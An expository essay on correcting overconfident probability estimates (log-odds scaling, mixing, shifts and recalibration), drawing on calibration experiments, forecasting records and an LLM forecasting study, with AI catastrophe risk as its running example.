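Suppose five colleagues tell you that the office will close on Friday. You have five separate reasons to believe it only if each of them found out separately. If they all read the same email, treating their reports as separate reasons counts the same evidence five times.

Bayes' rule shows how to correct this mistake. Someone starts with prior log-odds, *L*₀, and adds the weight of each piece of evidence to reach *L*. The total weight is therefore *L* − *L*₀. If she should have counted only a fraction *a* of it, her corrected log-odds are:

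*L*′ = *L*₀ + *a*(*L* − *L*₀)

This is log-odds scaling, with the prior as the anchor. It doesn't treat 50% as special unless the person started there.

Suppose the prior is 1% and both people counted all their evidence twice, so *a* is one half. To get from 1% to 99%, the pessimist needed evidence that multiplied her odds by 9,801. The correct multiplier is the square root of that, 99, which brings her only to 50%. The optimist, at 0.01%, had evidence that divided his odds by about 101. The correct divisor is about 10, which leaves him at 0.1%. Correcting the same mistake therefore lowers the pessimist's estimate by 49 percentage points and raises the optimist's by less than a tenth of a point. Her correction is also larger in log-odds, because she had claimed about twice as much evidence.

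With a prior of 1%, moving from 0.01% to 1% would discard all the evidence that had lowered the estimate, while moving from 99% to 90% would discard only about a quarter of the evidence that had raised it. With a prior of 50%, each move would discard about half of the evidence. People who accept that they double-counted evidence can therefore still disagree about the corrected probability if they started from different priors.

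Evidence is usually partly shared, not copied outright. Suppose *n* arguments are equally informative, and their errors follow a bell curve with the same correlation, *r*, between any two of them. Adding them up as if they were independent overstates the total, and the right fraction to keep is:

*a* = 1 / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For ten essays on AI risk with a correlation of 0.3, *a* is about 0.27, so together they should count for less than three independent ones. Even a modest correlation reduces their combined weight this much, because each new essay shares something with all the earlier ones. Nobody has measured this correlation for arguments about AI, but writers who read each other and use the same thought experiments surely don't make independent mistakes.

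Deferring to other people also causes double counting. *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay about how far to defer to others, recommends separating what you believe by your own lights from what you believe all things considered. Suppose a woman reaches 80% by herself and settles on 60% after hearing from equally capable people. If she announces only the 60%, anyone who combines it with those people's estimates will count their estimates twice. The essay recommends publishing the 80%, although few people outside a small community of forecasters and philosophers distinguish between the two kinds of belief.

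Someone can also weigh the evidence correctly but start from the wrong prior. Correcting the prior multiplies the final odds by the same factor whatever the evidence was, so this mistake calls for a log-odds shift. Someone who started from 10% and now thinks she should have started from 1% has to divide her final odds by 11, which lowers a final probability of 99% to 90%. The same change of prior would move the person at 0.01% even closer to zero.

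Scaling also assumes that people exaggerated all their evidence by the same proportion. Many people instead look harder for evidence on the side they already favor. If that is the mistake, discounting everything equally also weakens the evidence against their view. They would do better to go through the evidence again than to apply a single value of *a*.

### The judgment may be noisy

A doctor who looks at the same X-ray on Monday and Thursday may put the chance of a fracture at 20% one day and 40% the other. Her estimates differ because people aren't perfectly consistent, not because her medical theory is wrong or she counted something twice. Estimates that vary this much are probably inaccurate too.

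To model this, call the right log-odds *R*, meaning those the person would reach with unlimited care and the same evidence. What she actually states is *L* = *R* + error. Assume that the error follows a bell curve (a normal or Gaussian distribution) centered on zero, with a standard deviation, or typical size, of *s*. Assume too that the right answers to questions of this kind follow a bell curve in log-odds with mean *m* and standard deviation *t*. There are then two sources of information about *R*, the general run of such questions and her judgment of this one. For bell curves, the best combination weights each source by one over its variance (its standard deviation squared):

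*L*′ = (*m*/*t*² + *L*/*s*²) / (1/*t*² + 1/*s*²)

Rearranging gives:

*L*′ = *m* + *k*(*L* − *m*), where *k* = *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²)

This correction also scales the log-odds, but towards the average of the right answers. The noisier the judgment, the smaller *k* is and the more the estimate shrinks. A perfectly consistent judge has a *k* of 1 and should leave the estimate unchanged. The estimate should shrink towards 50% only if the right answers to such questions average 50%, and most proposed ways for humanity to end have been much less likely than that.

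The formula gives the middle of a range of possible values for *R*, which is not yet the probability to act on. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you enter a raffle with 100 tickets or one with a million. Your chance of winning is the average of the two probabilities, which is just over 0.5%. The midpoint in log-odds is only 0.01%. A seller who used the midpoint to price your ticket would lose money on average, because nearly all of your chance of winning comes from the smaller raffle.

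The same happens with a bell curve. Suppose a man thinks the right log-odds are centered on his estimate of 0.01%, with a standard deviation of 2, so that a typical error changes the odds by a factor of about seven. Averaging the probabilities over the whole curve gives 0.072%, about seven times his estimate, because an upward error in log-odds adds much more probability than an equal downward error removes. For small probabilities, averaging multiplies the central estimate by close to e^(*s*²/2), where *s* is now the standard deviation around his estimate. Here that is e², or about 7.4.

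For a woman at 99%, the same spread reduces the expected probability to 95.6%. Her odds fall by a factor of 4.6, so this averaging is closer to a log-odds shift than to mixing with 50%. A spread of about 3.1 would take her to 90% and the man from 0.01% to about 0.56%.

These numbers depend heavily on the part of the curve people know least about. With a spread of 2, about half of the 0.072% comes from the 2.3% of cases in which the right figure is above 0.5%. Suppose someone has no idea how low a probability is and spreads their belief evenly over the powers of ten from one in a trillion up to certainty. Their median is one in a million, but their expected probability is 3.6%. If that seems absurd, they gave too much weight to the top of the range. Claiming not to know the order of magnitude can therefore commit someone to a sizeable estimate of the risk without any evidence for it.

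In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) uses the same kind of noise to argue for a correction that can go the other way. In his dialogue, a mugger promises Pascal such an enormous reward for his wallet that even a tiny chance that the mugger is honest seems to make the trade worthwhile. Russell supposes that Pascal is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate that chance tenfold. Pascal's estimates are then unbiased in log-odds but too high on average as probabilities. The average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, well above the middle value.

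Noise can raise the man's 0.01% and lower Pascal's estimate because the two corrections hold different things fixed. Suppose the right figure is 0.01% and a crowd of people judge it with a spread of 2 in log-odds. Their answers average 0.072%, which is too high. If instead a man's own answer is 0.01% and the right figure could lie equally far on either side in log-odds, the possible right figures average 0.072%, so his answer is too low. To know whether to raise or lower his answer, he needs a view about what the right figures for such questions usually are.

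For small probabilities, the shrinkage and the averaging combine into one formula:

*L*″ ≈ *M* + *k*(*L* − *M*), where *M* = *m* + *t*²/2

*M* is roughly the log-odds of the average right probability, which is higher than the probability at the average log-odds. An estimate below the average right probability should therefore rise, and one above it should fall. Similarly, Russell has Pascal lower his estimates for muggers who seem unusually honest and raise them for those who seem unusually dishonest.

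For example, suppose the right answers center on 1%, and *t* and *s* are both 2, so *k* is one half. Shrinking takes 0.01% to 0.1%, and averaging then raises it to about 0.27%. Shrinking takes 99% to 50%, and averaging then leaves it there because the curve is symmetrical. The drop is large because a bell curve with these settings makes a right answer of 99% extremely unlikely in advance. Someone who thinks a few such questions do deserve 99% should use a curve with fatter tails and shrink less.

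### Can rewording make any probability moderate?

All of these corrections start from a probability, which a person can change by choosing a different claim to assess. Someone who gives 99% to an AI catastrophe must give 49.5% to the claim that an AI catastrophe will happen and the next card from a shuffled pack will be red. The 49.5% doesn't seem overconfident, but she is still just as confident about the catastrophe. This suggests that humility should apply to the inputs of a judgment, such as the argument and the evidence, rather than to the resulting probability.

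The objection is a serious problem for mechanical scaling. Scaling towards 50% with *k* = 0.478 moves 99% to 90%, but it moves 49.5% to 49.8%, which implies a probability of 99.5% for the catastrophe. So the rule makes her less confident when she states her belief directly and more confident when she adds a card. Changing the anchor to 25%, which is what a 50% anchor becomes once the card is included, doesn't remove the inconsistency, because the rule then gives 36%, which implies 72% for the catastrophe rather than 90%.

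Mixing doesn't have this problem if the fallback changes with the claim. With a 2% chance that the argument is broken, her probability for the catastrophe and the card together becomes 0.98 × 49.5% + 0.02 × 25%, or 49.01%, which is exactly half of the 98.02% she would reach without the card. With scaling, she has to correct the probability of the catastrophe first, then multiply by the card's 50%. This is reasonable because she may have misjudged the evidence about AI, but not the pack of cards.

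The problem gets worse when many steps are combined. AGB, an Effective Altruism Forum user with a background in finance, pointed out that long chains of events force everyone to be extremely confident about something. Surviving for a billion years means surviving a million successive millennia. If we refuse to put the chance of surviving any one millennium above 99.99%, the chance of surviving them all is at most about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. So capping the probability for each millennium makes us absurdly confident that we won't survive the full billion years.

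AGB also suspected that 1% seems like a natural minimum only because we count in percentages. If people normally used basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), they might treat 0.01% as the usual figure for something very unlikely. Someone who started at 0.01% would then already be at the figure caution seemed to require.

One reply to AGB was that almost anything can be described as a chain. Human extinction next year would require billions of deaths, but this doesn't make it billions of times less likely than a single death, because one cause could kill everyone. Similarly, one stable society could carry humanity through all the millennia. Another commenter, Max Daniel, used the example of a coin from a stranger's pocket. If the coin is fair, the probability of thirty heads in a row is about one in a billion. But if there is even a one-in-10,000 chance that both sides are heads,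 that possibility accounts for nearly all of the probability of getting thirty heads. Splitting an event into parts therefore justifies an extreme probability only if we are sure enough that the parts are independent.

AGB accepted that such doubts matter but answered that the arithmetic still requires extreme confidence somewhere, and that this confidence can be justified. A civilization that had already lasted half a billion years would have overwhelming evidence that it lived in a safe kind of world, so its chance of surviving another thousand years could reasonably be far above 99.99%.

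In the AI case, Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the probabilities of five stages to reach 2.6%. If he mixes each of the five inputs with 50%, giving the 50% a weight of 10%, the product rises only to 2.8%. If he applies the same mixture to the final answer instead, it rises to 7.3%. The smaller correction is right if each input might be a little wrong on its own, while the larger one is right if there is a 10% chance that the whole argument is misconceived and he would believe 50% without it. To choose between them, he has to say what he thinks might be wrong.

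A reader often knows only that someone said 99%, and can't tell whether the number came from a fragile theory or from a lot of repeated evidence. The reader can still check how often other 99% estimates proved correct, provided that those estimates answered ordinary questions and not questions combined with the draw of a playing card.

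## Which correction do calibration experiments fit?

A log-odds shift, log-odds scaling and mixing can all lower 99% to 90%, so we can tell them apart only by studying people who used many levels of confidence.

Mixing puts a ceiling on accuracy. If the fallback is 50% and has a weight of 20%, people's answers can't be right more than 90% of the time, however sure they are. Under a log-odds shift, accuracy soon gets close to 100% as confidence rises, because dividing odds of a million to one by 11 still leaves odds of about 91,000 to one. Under log-odds scaling, accuracy also keeps rising with confidence, but slowly.

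The most useful evidence therefore comes from people who express extreme confidence, but the usual method of studying calibration can hide it. Researchers sort answers into ranges, such as 60% to 69%, and count how many in each range are right (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976, *Calibration of Probabilities*). A top range of 90% to 100% would group answers given at odds of ten to one with answers given at odds of a million to one.

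### Odds of a million to one

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Knowing with Certainty*, studied how often people are wrong when they feel sure. In their first experiment, 361 paid volunteers answered general-knowledge questions and gave the probability that each answer was right. They were overconfident, and wrong too often even when they claimed to be certain. But someone who writes 100% may just be rounding up from 98%, so in three further experiments the researchers asked for odds, which have no upper limit and make it easy to distinguish a hundred to one from a million to one.

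In Experiment 2, 66 people each answered 106 questions about which of two causes of death, such as tornadoes or asthma, was more common in the United States. They chose one and then gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 10:1, which imply a 91% chance of being right, they were right 66% of the time. They were right 73% of the time at 100:1, 87% at 10,000:1, and 90% at 1,000,000:1.

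The earlier participants may have been wrong so often because they didn't understand odds, so Experiment 3 gave 40 new people a lecture on how odds correspond to probabilities and what good calibration requires before they answered the same questions. The lecture helped. Accuracy at 100:1 was 87% instead of 73%, and people gave extreme odds less often, but they were still wrong 4% of the time at a million to one. Experiment 4 replaced the causes of death with general-knowledge questions, and its 42 participants were wrong 6% of the time at those odds. Both figures are close to the 5% that Alexander cited against his readers.

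The researchers also tested whether people took their odds seriously by offering them a bet. A participant would pay a dollar for every wrong answer to which she had given odds of 50:1 or more. For each answer at those odds, right or wrong, the experimenter would draw a chip from a bag of 100 white chips and two red ones, and pay her a dollar if it was red. Anyone whose odds were accurate could expect to break even or come out ahead. Most people offered the bet accepted it. At the error rate in Experiment 4, even an answer given odds of a million to one would have cost them six cents on average and earned them two.

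### Which rule fits best?

The next table shows how strong each correction would have to be to turn the stated odds in Experiment 2 into the accuracy people achieved. The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracies and don't appear in the 1977 paper.

| Stated odds | Correct answers | Scaling, *k* | Mixing weight on 50% | Shift factor, *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 66% | 0.29 | 0.61 | 5 |
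| 100:1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.53 | 37 |
| 1,000:1 | 81% | 0.21 | 0.38 | 235 |
| 10,000:1 | 87% | 0.21 | 0.26 | 1,500 |
| 1,000,000:1 | 90% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 111,000 |

If one of the rules were exactly right, its column would contain the same number in every row, but no column does. The shift factor grows more than 20,000-fold, so these people clearly didn't exaggerate their odds by a fixed factor. The mixing weight falls to a third of its starting value. The scaling constant falls by a little under half, and it hardly changes between 100:1 and 10,000:1.

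We can also set each rule so that it's correct at 100:1 and see what it predicts elsewhere.

| Stated odds | Correct answers | Scaling | Mixing with 50% | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 66% | 62% | 69% | 21% |
| 1,000:1 | 81% | 82% | 73% | 96% |
| 10,000:1 | 87% | 88% | 73% | 99.6% |
| 1,000,000:1 | 90% | 95% | 73% | 99.996% |

Scaling fits best by a wide margin, though it predicts only half as many mistakes at 1,000,000:1 as people made. Mixing fails because 1,000:1 and 1,000,000:1 differ by only a tenth of a percentage point in probability, so any weighted average on the ordinary probability scale gives nearly the same result for both. But people were right 81% of the time at the lower odds and 90% at the higher. Their extreme odds were far too high but still carried information about which answers were more likely to be right, and scaling preserves more of it.

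This counts against an old way of correcting forecasts. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a proposal by Emir Shuford and Thomas Brown to fit a straight line to accuracy plotted against stated probability, then use the line to correct later answers. A straight line on the probability scale is the mixing rule with its anchor and weight chosen to fit the data. It may work well enough between 50% and 90%, but it can't distinguish odds of a thousand to one from odds of a million to one.

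Even the scaling constant falls at the highest odds, possibly because some questions mislead nearly everyone. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Someone who is sure that they come from Ireland will be wrong whether she says 100:1 or 1,000,000:1, so a few such questions would limit accuracy at every level of confidence. They can't be the whole problem, because then the mixing weight would be constant, and it isn't. But a small ceiling on accuracy, combined with scaling, could produce roughly the pattern in the table.

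Another possible reason is that the rows draw on different people. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that calibration is a property of individuals, and that pooling their answers can hide large differences between them. Cautious people may rarely have written 1,000,000:1, in which case the last row would come mostly from those who exaggerate most. Each person's *k* might then be constant even though the pooled figure falls.

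How much people exaggerate also varies too widely for 0.2 to apply in general. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that weather forecasters, who give probabilities every day and soon find out whether it rained, are quite well calibrated, so their *k* must be close to 1. But people who gave ranges for unknown quantities, such as the cost of a project, did about as badly as those in Experiment 2. Their ranges should have missed the true value 2% of the time, but missed it 20% to 50% of the time. Correcting a stated 98% to 80% requires a *k* of 0.36, and correcting it to 50% requires a *k* of zero.

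### Why 0.01% doesn't become 13%

The people in Experiment 2 who gave odds of 10,000:1 in favor of one cause of death implicitly gave the other about a 0.01% chance, but the other was the right answer 13% of the time. That error rate alone doesn't justify telling the man who gives AI catastrophe a 0.01% chance to raise his estimate to 13%.

A two-choice quiz question is written so that one of its two answers is right. Before anyone thinks about tornadoes or asthma, each answer has a 50% chance of being true, and if the chosen answer is wrong, the rejected one is right. Claims about the world don't generally come in such pairs. If you give a 0.01% chance that a meteorite will hit your house this year, distrusting your own judgment is no reason to raise that chance to 13%, because meteorites almost never hit houses.

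Quizzes that ask about one statement at a time have the same problem. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe quizzes in which people read a statement such as "Absinthe is a precious stone" and give the probability that it's true. This format resembles a question about AI catastrophe more closely, but the quiz writers still decide how many of the statements are true. Overconfident people will give very low probabilities to many true statements if half the statements are true, but will make that mistake far less often if only one in a thousand is.

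The quiz supplies both a value of *k* and an anchor, but only *k* has any chance of carrying over to catastrophic risk. With the quiz's anchor of 50%, a *k* of 0.21 moves 99% down to 72% and 0.01% up to 13%. With an anchor of 1%, the same *k* moves 99% down to 6.5% and 0.01% up to only 0.38%. Changing the anchor therefore makes the correction much milder for the man at 0.01% and much harsher for the woman at 99%.

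Applying either pair of numbers to AI would be rash. A volunteer guessing about asthma after a few seconds' thought may exaggerate more than someone who has studied a question for years, or less, since she has no reputation or theory to defend. The experiment gives some reason to prefer scaling to the other rules when people exaggerate what they know, but we can't infer from it how strongly to scale a particular person's probability of catastrophe.

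### Recalibration with a slope and an intercept

Researchers who correct forecasts usually don't assume an anchor of 50%. They plot the log-odds and draw a straight line:

new log-odds = slope × old log-odds + intercept

This is linear-in-log-odds recalibration, the formula that Guthrie and Franck used on their hockey forecasts, in which the slope scales and the intercept shifts. Unless the slope is 1, the line has an anchor, which is the one forecast that the correction leaves alone. *Dissecting Bayes*, which tested how well people estimate probabilities from small samples of points, writes the formula with that anchor, *p*₀, in place of the intercept:

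intercept = (1 − slope) × ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀))

Researchers can let the data decide how much to shift and how much to scale, but the formula doesn't contain mixing.

If all five rows of Experiment 2 get equal weight, the best-fitting line has a slope of about 0.14 and an intercept of about 0.42. It predicts accuracies of 68%, 74%, 80%, 85% and 91%, each within three percentage points of the observed accuracy. It fits better than scaling alone, as expected, because it has an extra number to adjust. But it also predicts that people who call the two answers equally likely will be right 60% of the time, which makes little sense because they have no idea which to choose. The line describes the extreme answers well but shouldn't be extended to the middle.

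The formula is appealing partly because similar lines appear in unrelated tasks. Zhang and Maloney (2012), in *Ubiquitous Log Odds*, found very similar patterns of distortion when people make decisions, judge what they see and plan movements. The formula is also convenient. Guthrie and Franck point out that fitting the line is a special case of logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, so any statistician can do it with ordinary software. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) describes the method as widely used to correct individual forecasts. Engineers also correct neural networks by adjusting only the slope, which is called temperature scaling.

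Using the slope alone brings back the 50% anchor. According to *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs*, this simplified version dates back to 1978 and has improved group forecasts of geopolitical events. The paper's own method starts the correction from an estimate of the prior that forecasters share. That seems much better for rare events, although people who disagree about AI catastrophe may not share a prior.

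If a correction includes an intercept, the result depends on which outcome is corrected. Suppose a record of forecasts shows that people expect too many disasters, and that halving the odds of disaster corrects them. A woman who gives catastrophe 99% should then move to 98%. But if she applies the same formula to her 1% chance of survival, she ends up at 99.5% for catastrophe. Guthrie and Franck note that forecasters have to correct one outcome and subtract the result from 1 to get the other. A slope alone doesn't cause this problem, since it treats both outcomes alike.

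Shrinking isn't always the correction that best fits real forecasts. The Aggregative Contingent Estimation System, a project that collected predictions about world events, asked volunteers questions such as whether Greece would default on its debt in July 2011. In one set of 176 questions, answered by 1,401 people, most of the events didn't happen, and people generally overestimated how likely the events were. The correction that best fit the group's average log-odds had a slope of about 1.16 and an intercept that halved the odds. In the running examples, it would leave 99% at 99% and lower 0.01% to about 0.001%.

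Nobody should apply this correction to them, because it corrects a group's average instead of one person's estimate, and the questions were nothing like AI catastrophe. But the quiz and the forecasting project led to opposite advice for a man whose estimate is 0.01%, even though both sets of people were poorly calibrated. The volunteers' main mistake was expecting too many dramatic events, and moving everyone towards 50% would have made it worse.

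Even a good record may leave the slope uncertain. Guthrie and Franck calculated the probability that a set of hockey forecasts was well calibrated, given a season's results. When they lowered the probability they required from 99% to 95%, they could widen the range of forecasts from 26–78% to 10–91%, which nearly doubles the spread in log-odds. If a season of professional hockey results is compatible with such different slopes, we can't expect to find the right slope for AI catastrophe from a handful of resolved questions about AI.

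*BRcal* (Guthrie and Franck, 2024), which presents software for the method, also uses the same hockey data to correct a set of random numbers, which have no skill as forecasts. The best correction moved them all close to 53%, the share of games that home teams won. A forecaster who knows nothing should predict the base rate, which is close to 50% in hockey only by coincidence.

### Why perception experiments seem to give the opposite advice

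Zhang and Maloney's lines describe how a true probability or frequency becomes a judgment. The recalibration line goes the other way, from a judgment to the probability we should believe. The two are easy to confuse because both are straight lines in log-odds, often with slopes below 1.

Suppose someone's perception halves every log-odds, so that she judges a true probability of 0.01% to be about 1%. Her judgments are too close to 50%, and the right correction is to double the log-odds, which lowers her 1% to about 0.01%. This is the opposite of the man's correction. In *Dissecting Bayes*, for example, participants systematically overestimated small and medium probabilities. Someone who corrected for this would lower their low estimates.

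We also have no reason to expect a single slope to hold at every probability. *The bounded log-odds model of frequency and probability distortion* (2019) reports that experimenters can change both the slope and the intercept by changing the task. In the model, the mind represents log-odds on a scale with a limited range. *The bounded rationality of probability distortion* uses the same model to explain why people misjudge probabilities so systematically. A bathroom scale that stops at 150 kilograms gives the same reading for every heavier load, so no slope applied to its readings can recover the differences. If the mind has similar limits, one in a million and one in a billion may feel much the same, and a line fitted to ordinary frequencies would be a poor guide to either.

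### Could random error explain the overconfidence?

Suppose a quiz player would, after careful thought, give herself a 70% chance of being right on every question, and she is right 70% of the time. But the probabilities she writes down vary at random, with 90% on half of the questions and 50% on the rest. She is right 70% of the time in both groups, so she looks overconfident when she writes 90% and underconfident when she writes 50%. Yet her probabilities average 70%, and she has no bias in either direction.

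Erev, Wallsten and Budescu used this idea in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (1994) to explain a contradiction in psychology. Researchers who started from the correct probability and looked at people's judgments of it generally found the judgments too cautious, but those who started from people's stated confidence and checked how often they were right generally found overconfidence. Erev and colleagues argued that random error can produce both results from the same judgments.

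Whether people look too cautious can also depend on the scale, because errors that cancel in log-odds don't cancel in probabilities, as with Pascal's estimates. Suppose the right answer is 99%, and a woman's errors are equally likely to multiply or divide her odds by 11. Her answers average 99% in log-odds but 95% in probabilities, and someone who saw only the 95% average might tell her to be bolder.

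The right correction for random error depends on the kind of error. If errors follow a bell curve in log-odds, the right correction is scaling, as in the noise model of the previous section. If people occasionally write down a number unrelated to their beliefs, the right correction is mixing, because a fixed share of their answers is worthless. Suppose one in five of the million-to-one answers in Experiment 2 was a slip of this kind, and half of the slips happened to be right. Accuracy would then be the observed 90%. But at 100:1, more than half of the answers would have to be slips, so a constant rate of slips can't explain the whole table.

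Bell-shaped errors would have to be very large to do so. A *k* of about 0.2 means that the typical error is twice as large as the real differences between questions. If the same people answered the same questions again, with no memory of their earlier answers, the correlation between the two sets of log-odds would be only about 0.2. It seems unlikely that people's judgments about tornadoes and asthma are that inconsistent. The lecture also suggests that the errors were not that large, because it's easier to see how a lecture could stop people from misusing large odds than how it could make their judgment much steadier.

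So some of the overconfidence was probably real. Six years after Erev and colleagues' article, the same journal published a critique of it, *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000).

How much this matters depends on who is making the correction. A stranger who hears someone give odds of 100:1 in that quiz should expect her to be right about 73% of the time, whether she is biased or erratic. If her judgment is erratic, she can remove much of the error herself, without any formula, by answering the question on several different days and averaging the results. Averaging won't remove a bias, because she'll repeat the same mistake every day.

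### Shrinking the forecasts of an AI system

People remember their earlier answers, so it's hard to get ten independent judgments from one person, but an AI system can start afresh each time. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* used this to compare several corrections on 1,587 forecasting questions about subjects such as elections, sports and economics. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, made the forecasts and could search only news articles published before each question's date.

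For each question, the researchers had another model write related ones, such as the opposite outcome or a weaker version of the same claim. If the original question was whether a candidate would win by at least 5%, a related one might be whether she would win by at least 1%. Each original and its related questions formed a group of about seven on average. The researchers then moved each forecast towards its group's average. They moved it further if the model's ten answers to the questions in that group varied a lot, and less if the forecasts in the group were far apart. This is mixing on the probability scale, with the group average as the anchor and the measured noise setting the weight.

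| Correction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Shrinking towards the group average, in probabilities | −0.88% |
| The same, with a separate weight for each question | −1.64% |
| Shrinking towards zero, in probabilities | −1.21% |
| Shrinking towards the group average, in log-odds | +2.31% |
| Platt scaling by √3 | +1.68% |
| Averaging ten answers to the same question | −6.57% |

Lower scores are better, so shrinking the forecasts on the probability scale barely helped, while shrinking them on the log-odds scale did more harm than stretching the forecasts by √3.

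The researchers shrank forecasts towards a group average rather than a base rate, so this result need not contradict the quiz, where scaling in log-odds fit best. When a group contains a question and its opposite, its average is a poor guide to how likely either one is. The choice of scale also changes the anchor, since one forecast near zero pulls a log-odds average down much further than an ordinary average. That may be why the log-odds version did worse. Forecasts of 0.01% and 1% also get almost the same Brier score, so the test couldn't have shown which scale is better for remote catastrophes.

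The test is more informative about random error. The model's answers contained a good deal of noise, and averaging ten answers to the same question removed it better than shrinking a single answer towards the group average, improving the score about seven times as much.

The researchers' own method was to train a smaller language model to read the forecasts in a group, along with the reasoning behind each one, and revise them. This improved the score by 9.3%, although its lead over the ten-answer average was small enough to be due to chance. When they removed the reasoning and left only the questions and the numbers, the improvement fell to 2.7%.

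## Can forecasters' answers and records distinguish 0.01% from 1%?

Both the Brier score and the log score give a smaller penalty, on average, for saying 0.01% when the right figure is 1% than for saying 99% when it is 90%. The smaller the penalty per question, the more questions it takes to tell the mistake from luck. A forecaster who is too sure that something won't happen can therefore keep a respectable record for a long time.

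### How many forecasts would it take?

Suppose a woman gives a 1% chance to every event on a long list, and a man gives 0.01% to the same events. We start with even odds on which of them is right. Each time we learn an outcome, we multiply the odds in her favor by the probability she gave to that outcome, divided by the probability he gave to it. If she is right, the logarithm of this multiplier averages 0.036, which is also his average penalty under the log score for saying 0.01% instead of 1%.

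The evidence reaches 20:1 in her favor when the logarithms add up to ln 20, or about 3.00, which takes about 83 questions at 0.036 per question. Telling a correct 90% from a mistaken 99% takes only about 21 questions, because each contributes 0.144. Both comparisons take more questions when the more extreme forecaster is right.

| Right probability | Mistaken forecast | Average evidence per question | Questions for 20:1 |
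|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 0.144 | 21 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.071 | 42 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.036 | 83 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.0095 | 316 |

The man needs more than 300 questions to show that he is right, because each event that fails to happen raises the odds that he is right by only about 1%. The readers who wanted one in a million on the 2015 calculator would need a record of about 30,000 events, none of which happened, to favor that probability over 0.01% by 20:1.

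These figures are averages, and the actual evidence depends heavily on how many of the rare events happen. If the woman is right and we ask 83 questions, there is a 43% chance that none of the events happens, and the record then favors the man by about 2.3 to 1. If exactly one happens, it favors her by about 44 to 1. We would need about 470 questions to have a 95% chance of reaching 20:1 in her favor, compared with about 90 to tell 90% from 99%.

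The questions also have to be independent. Eighty-three forecasts about whether different banks will fail this year are closer to a single forecast about whether there will be a financial crisis.

### What an ordinary record rewards

Few people have answered 470 independent questions about very unlikely events. Most forecasters' records mix a few such questions with many about elections, prices and sports, which makes skill at estimating small probabilities even harder to detect.

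*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains why the Brier score barely distinguishes forecasts of 0.01% from forecasts of 1%. A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate, *b*, gets an average score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 for events with a 50% chance and 0.0099 for events with a 1% chance. Even someone who knew in advance which of the 1% events would happen could improve on that score by only 0.0099 per question.

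In their example, 50 of 100 questions have a base rate of 50% and the other 50 have a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50% on each of the remaining questions, and she scores about 0.125. Another answers 5% on every rare-event question but has some skill on the rest, where he scores 0.15 instead of the 0.25 he would get by always answering 50%. His overall score is about 0.10, which beats hers because lower is better, even though predicting every rare event is far harder than what he did.

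Checking calibration can also be misleading. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals choosing a pope from among themselves. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because one in a hundred of his 1% forecasts comes true. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the others. Her calibration looks worse, because one in five of her 10% forecasts comes true and none of her 0.5% forecasts do. But her forecasts are more useful, and she gets better Brier and log scores.

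Mistakes in recording outcomes matter most when probabilities are very low. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for questions whose outcomes an AI search tool had looked up. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives 0.01% to each of thousands of events, and the record-keeper gets 1% of the outcomes wrong. About 1.01% of the events will then appear to have happened. It will look as if the forecaster should have said 1%, and a rival who never goes below 1% will get a better log score. To distinguish 0.01% from 1%, we need hundreds of questions and records with an error rate far below 1%.

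### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on anyone's probability of AI catastrophe. They think a forecaster can justify a number to a skeptic with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a good record. For asteroids, astronomers have thousands of observed small impacts and the physics to estimate the effects of large ones. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find no similar enough past cases and no reliable theory, so only the forecaster's record could justify a number.

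Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that a forecaster's record can't help distinguish 0.01% from 1%. Two forecasters answer different sets of questions, each with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know and report the true probabilities, except that one never goes below 1%, so she says 1% even when the truth is one in a million. They calculate that each forecaster would have to answer about a hundred million questions under the log score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for a 95% chance that the forecaster without this floor gets the better score.

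The number of questions needed is so large because the floor affects only one question in a hundred, and makes little difference even there. If the floor is *ε*, the average gap between the forecasters' scores is proportional to *ε*² under the log score and *ε*³ under the Brier score. Luck makes their scores vary by much more than that. The number of questions needed grows with the square of the ratio of this variation to the average gap, so it is proportional to 1/*ε*⁴ under the log score and 1/*ε*⁶ under the Brier score. With a floor of 1%, 1/*ε*⁴ is 10⁸ and 1/*ε*⁶ is 10¹².

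Most of that luck disappears if both forecasters answer the same questions. They give identical forecasts for everything above 1%, so an upset in a close election costs them exactly the same. Only the questions below 1% can separate them. The average gap in log score is then about 0.000025 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.005. A 95% chance of ranking them correctly requires the average to be about 1.645 standard errors above zero, so:

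*N* ≈ (1.645 × 0.005 / 0.000025)² ≈ 108,000

The Brier score needs about 80,000 questions. Only about 1,000 of the 108,000 questions concern events below 1%, and the test could omit the others because they contribute nothing. A test with 1,000 questions about rare events would be large but feasible. Telling a consistent 0.01% from a consistent 1% would take even fewer questions because the forecasts differ by more.

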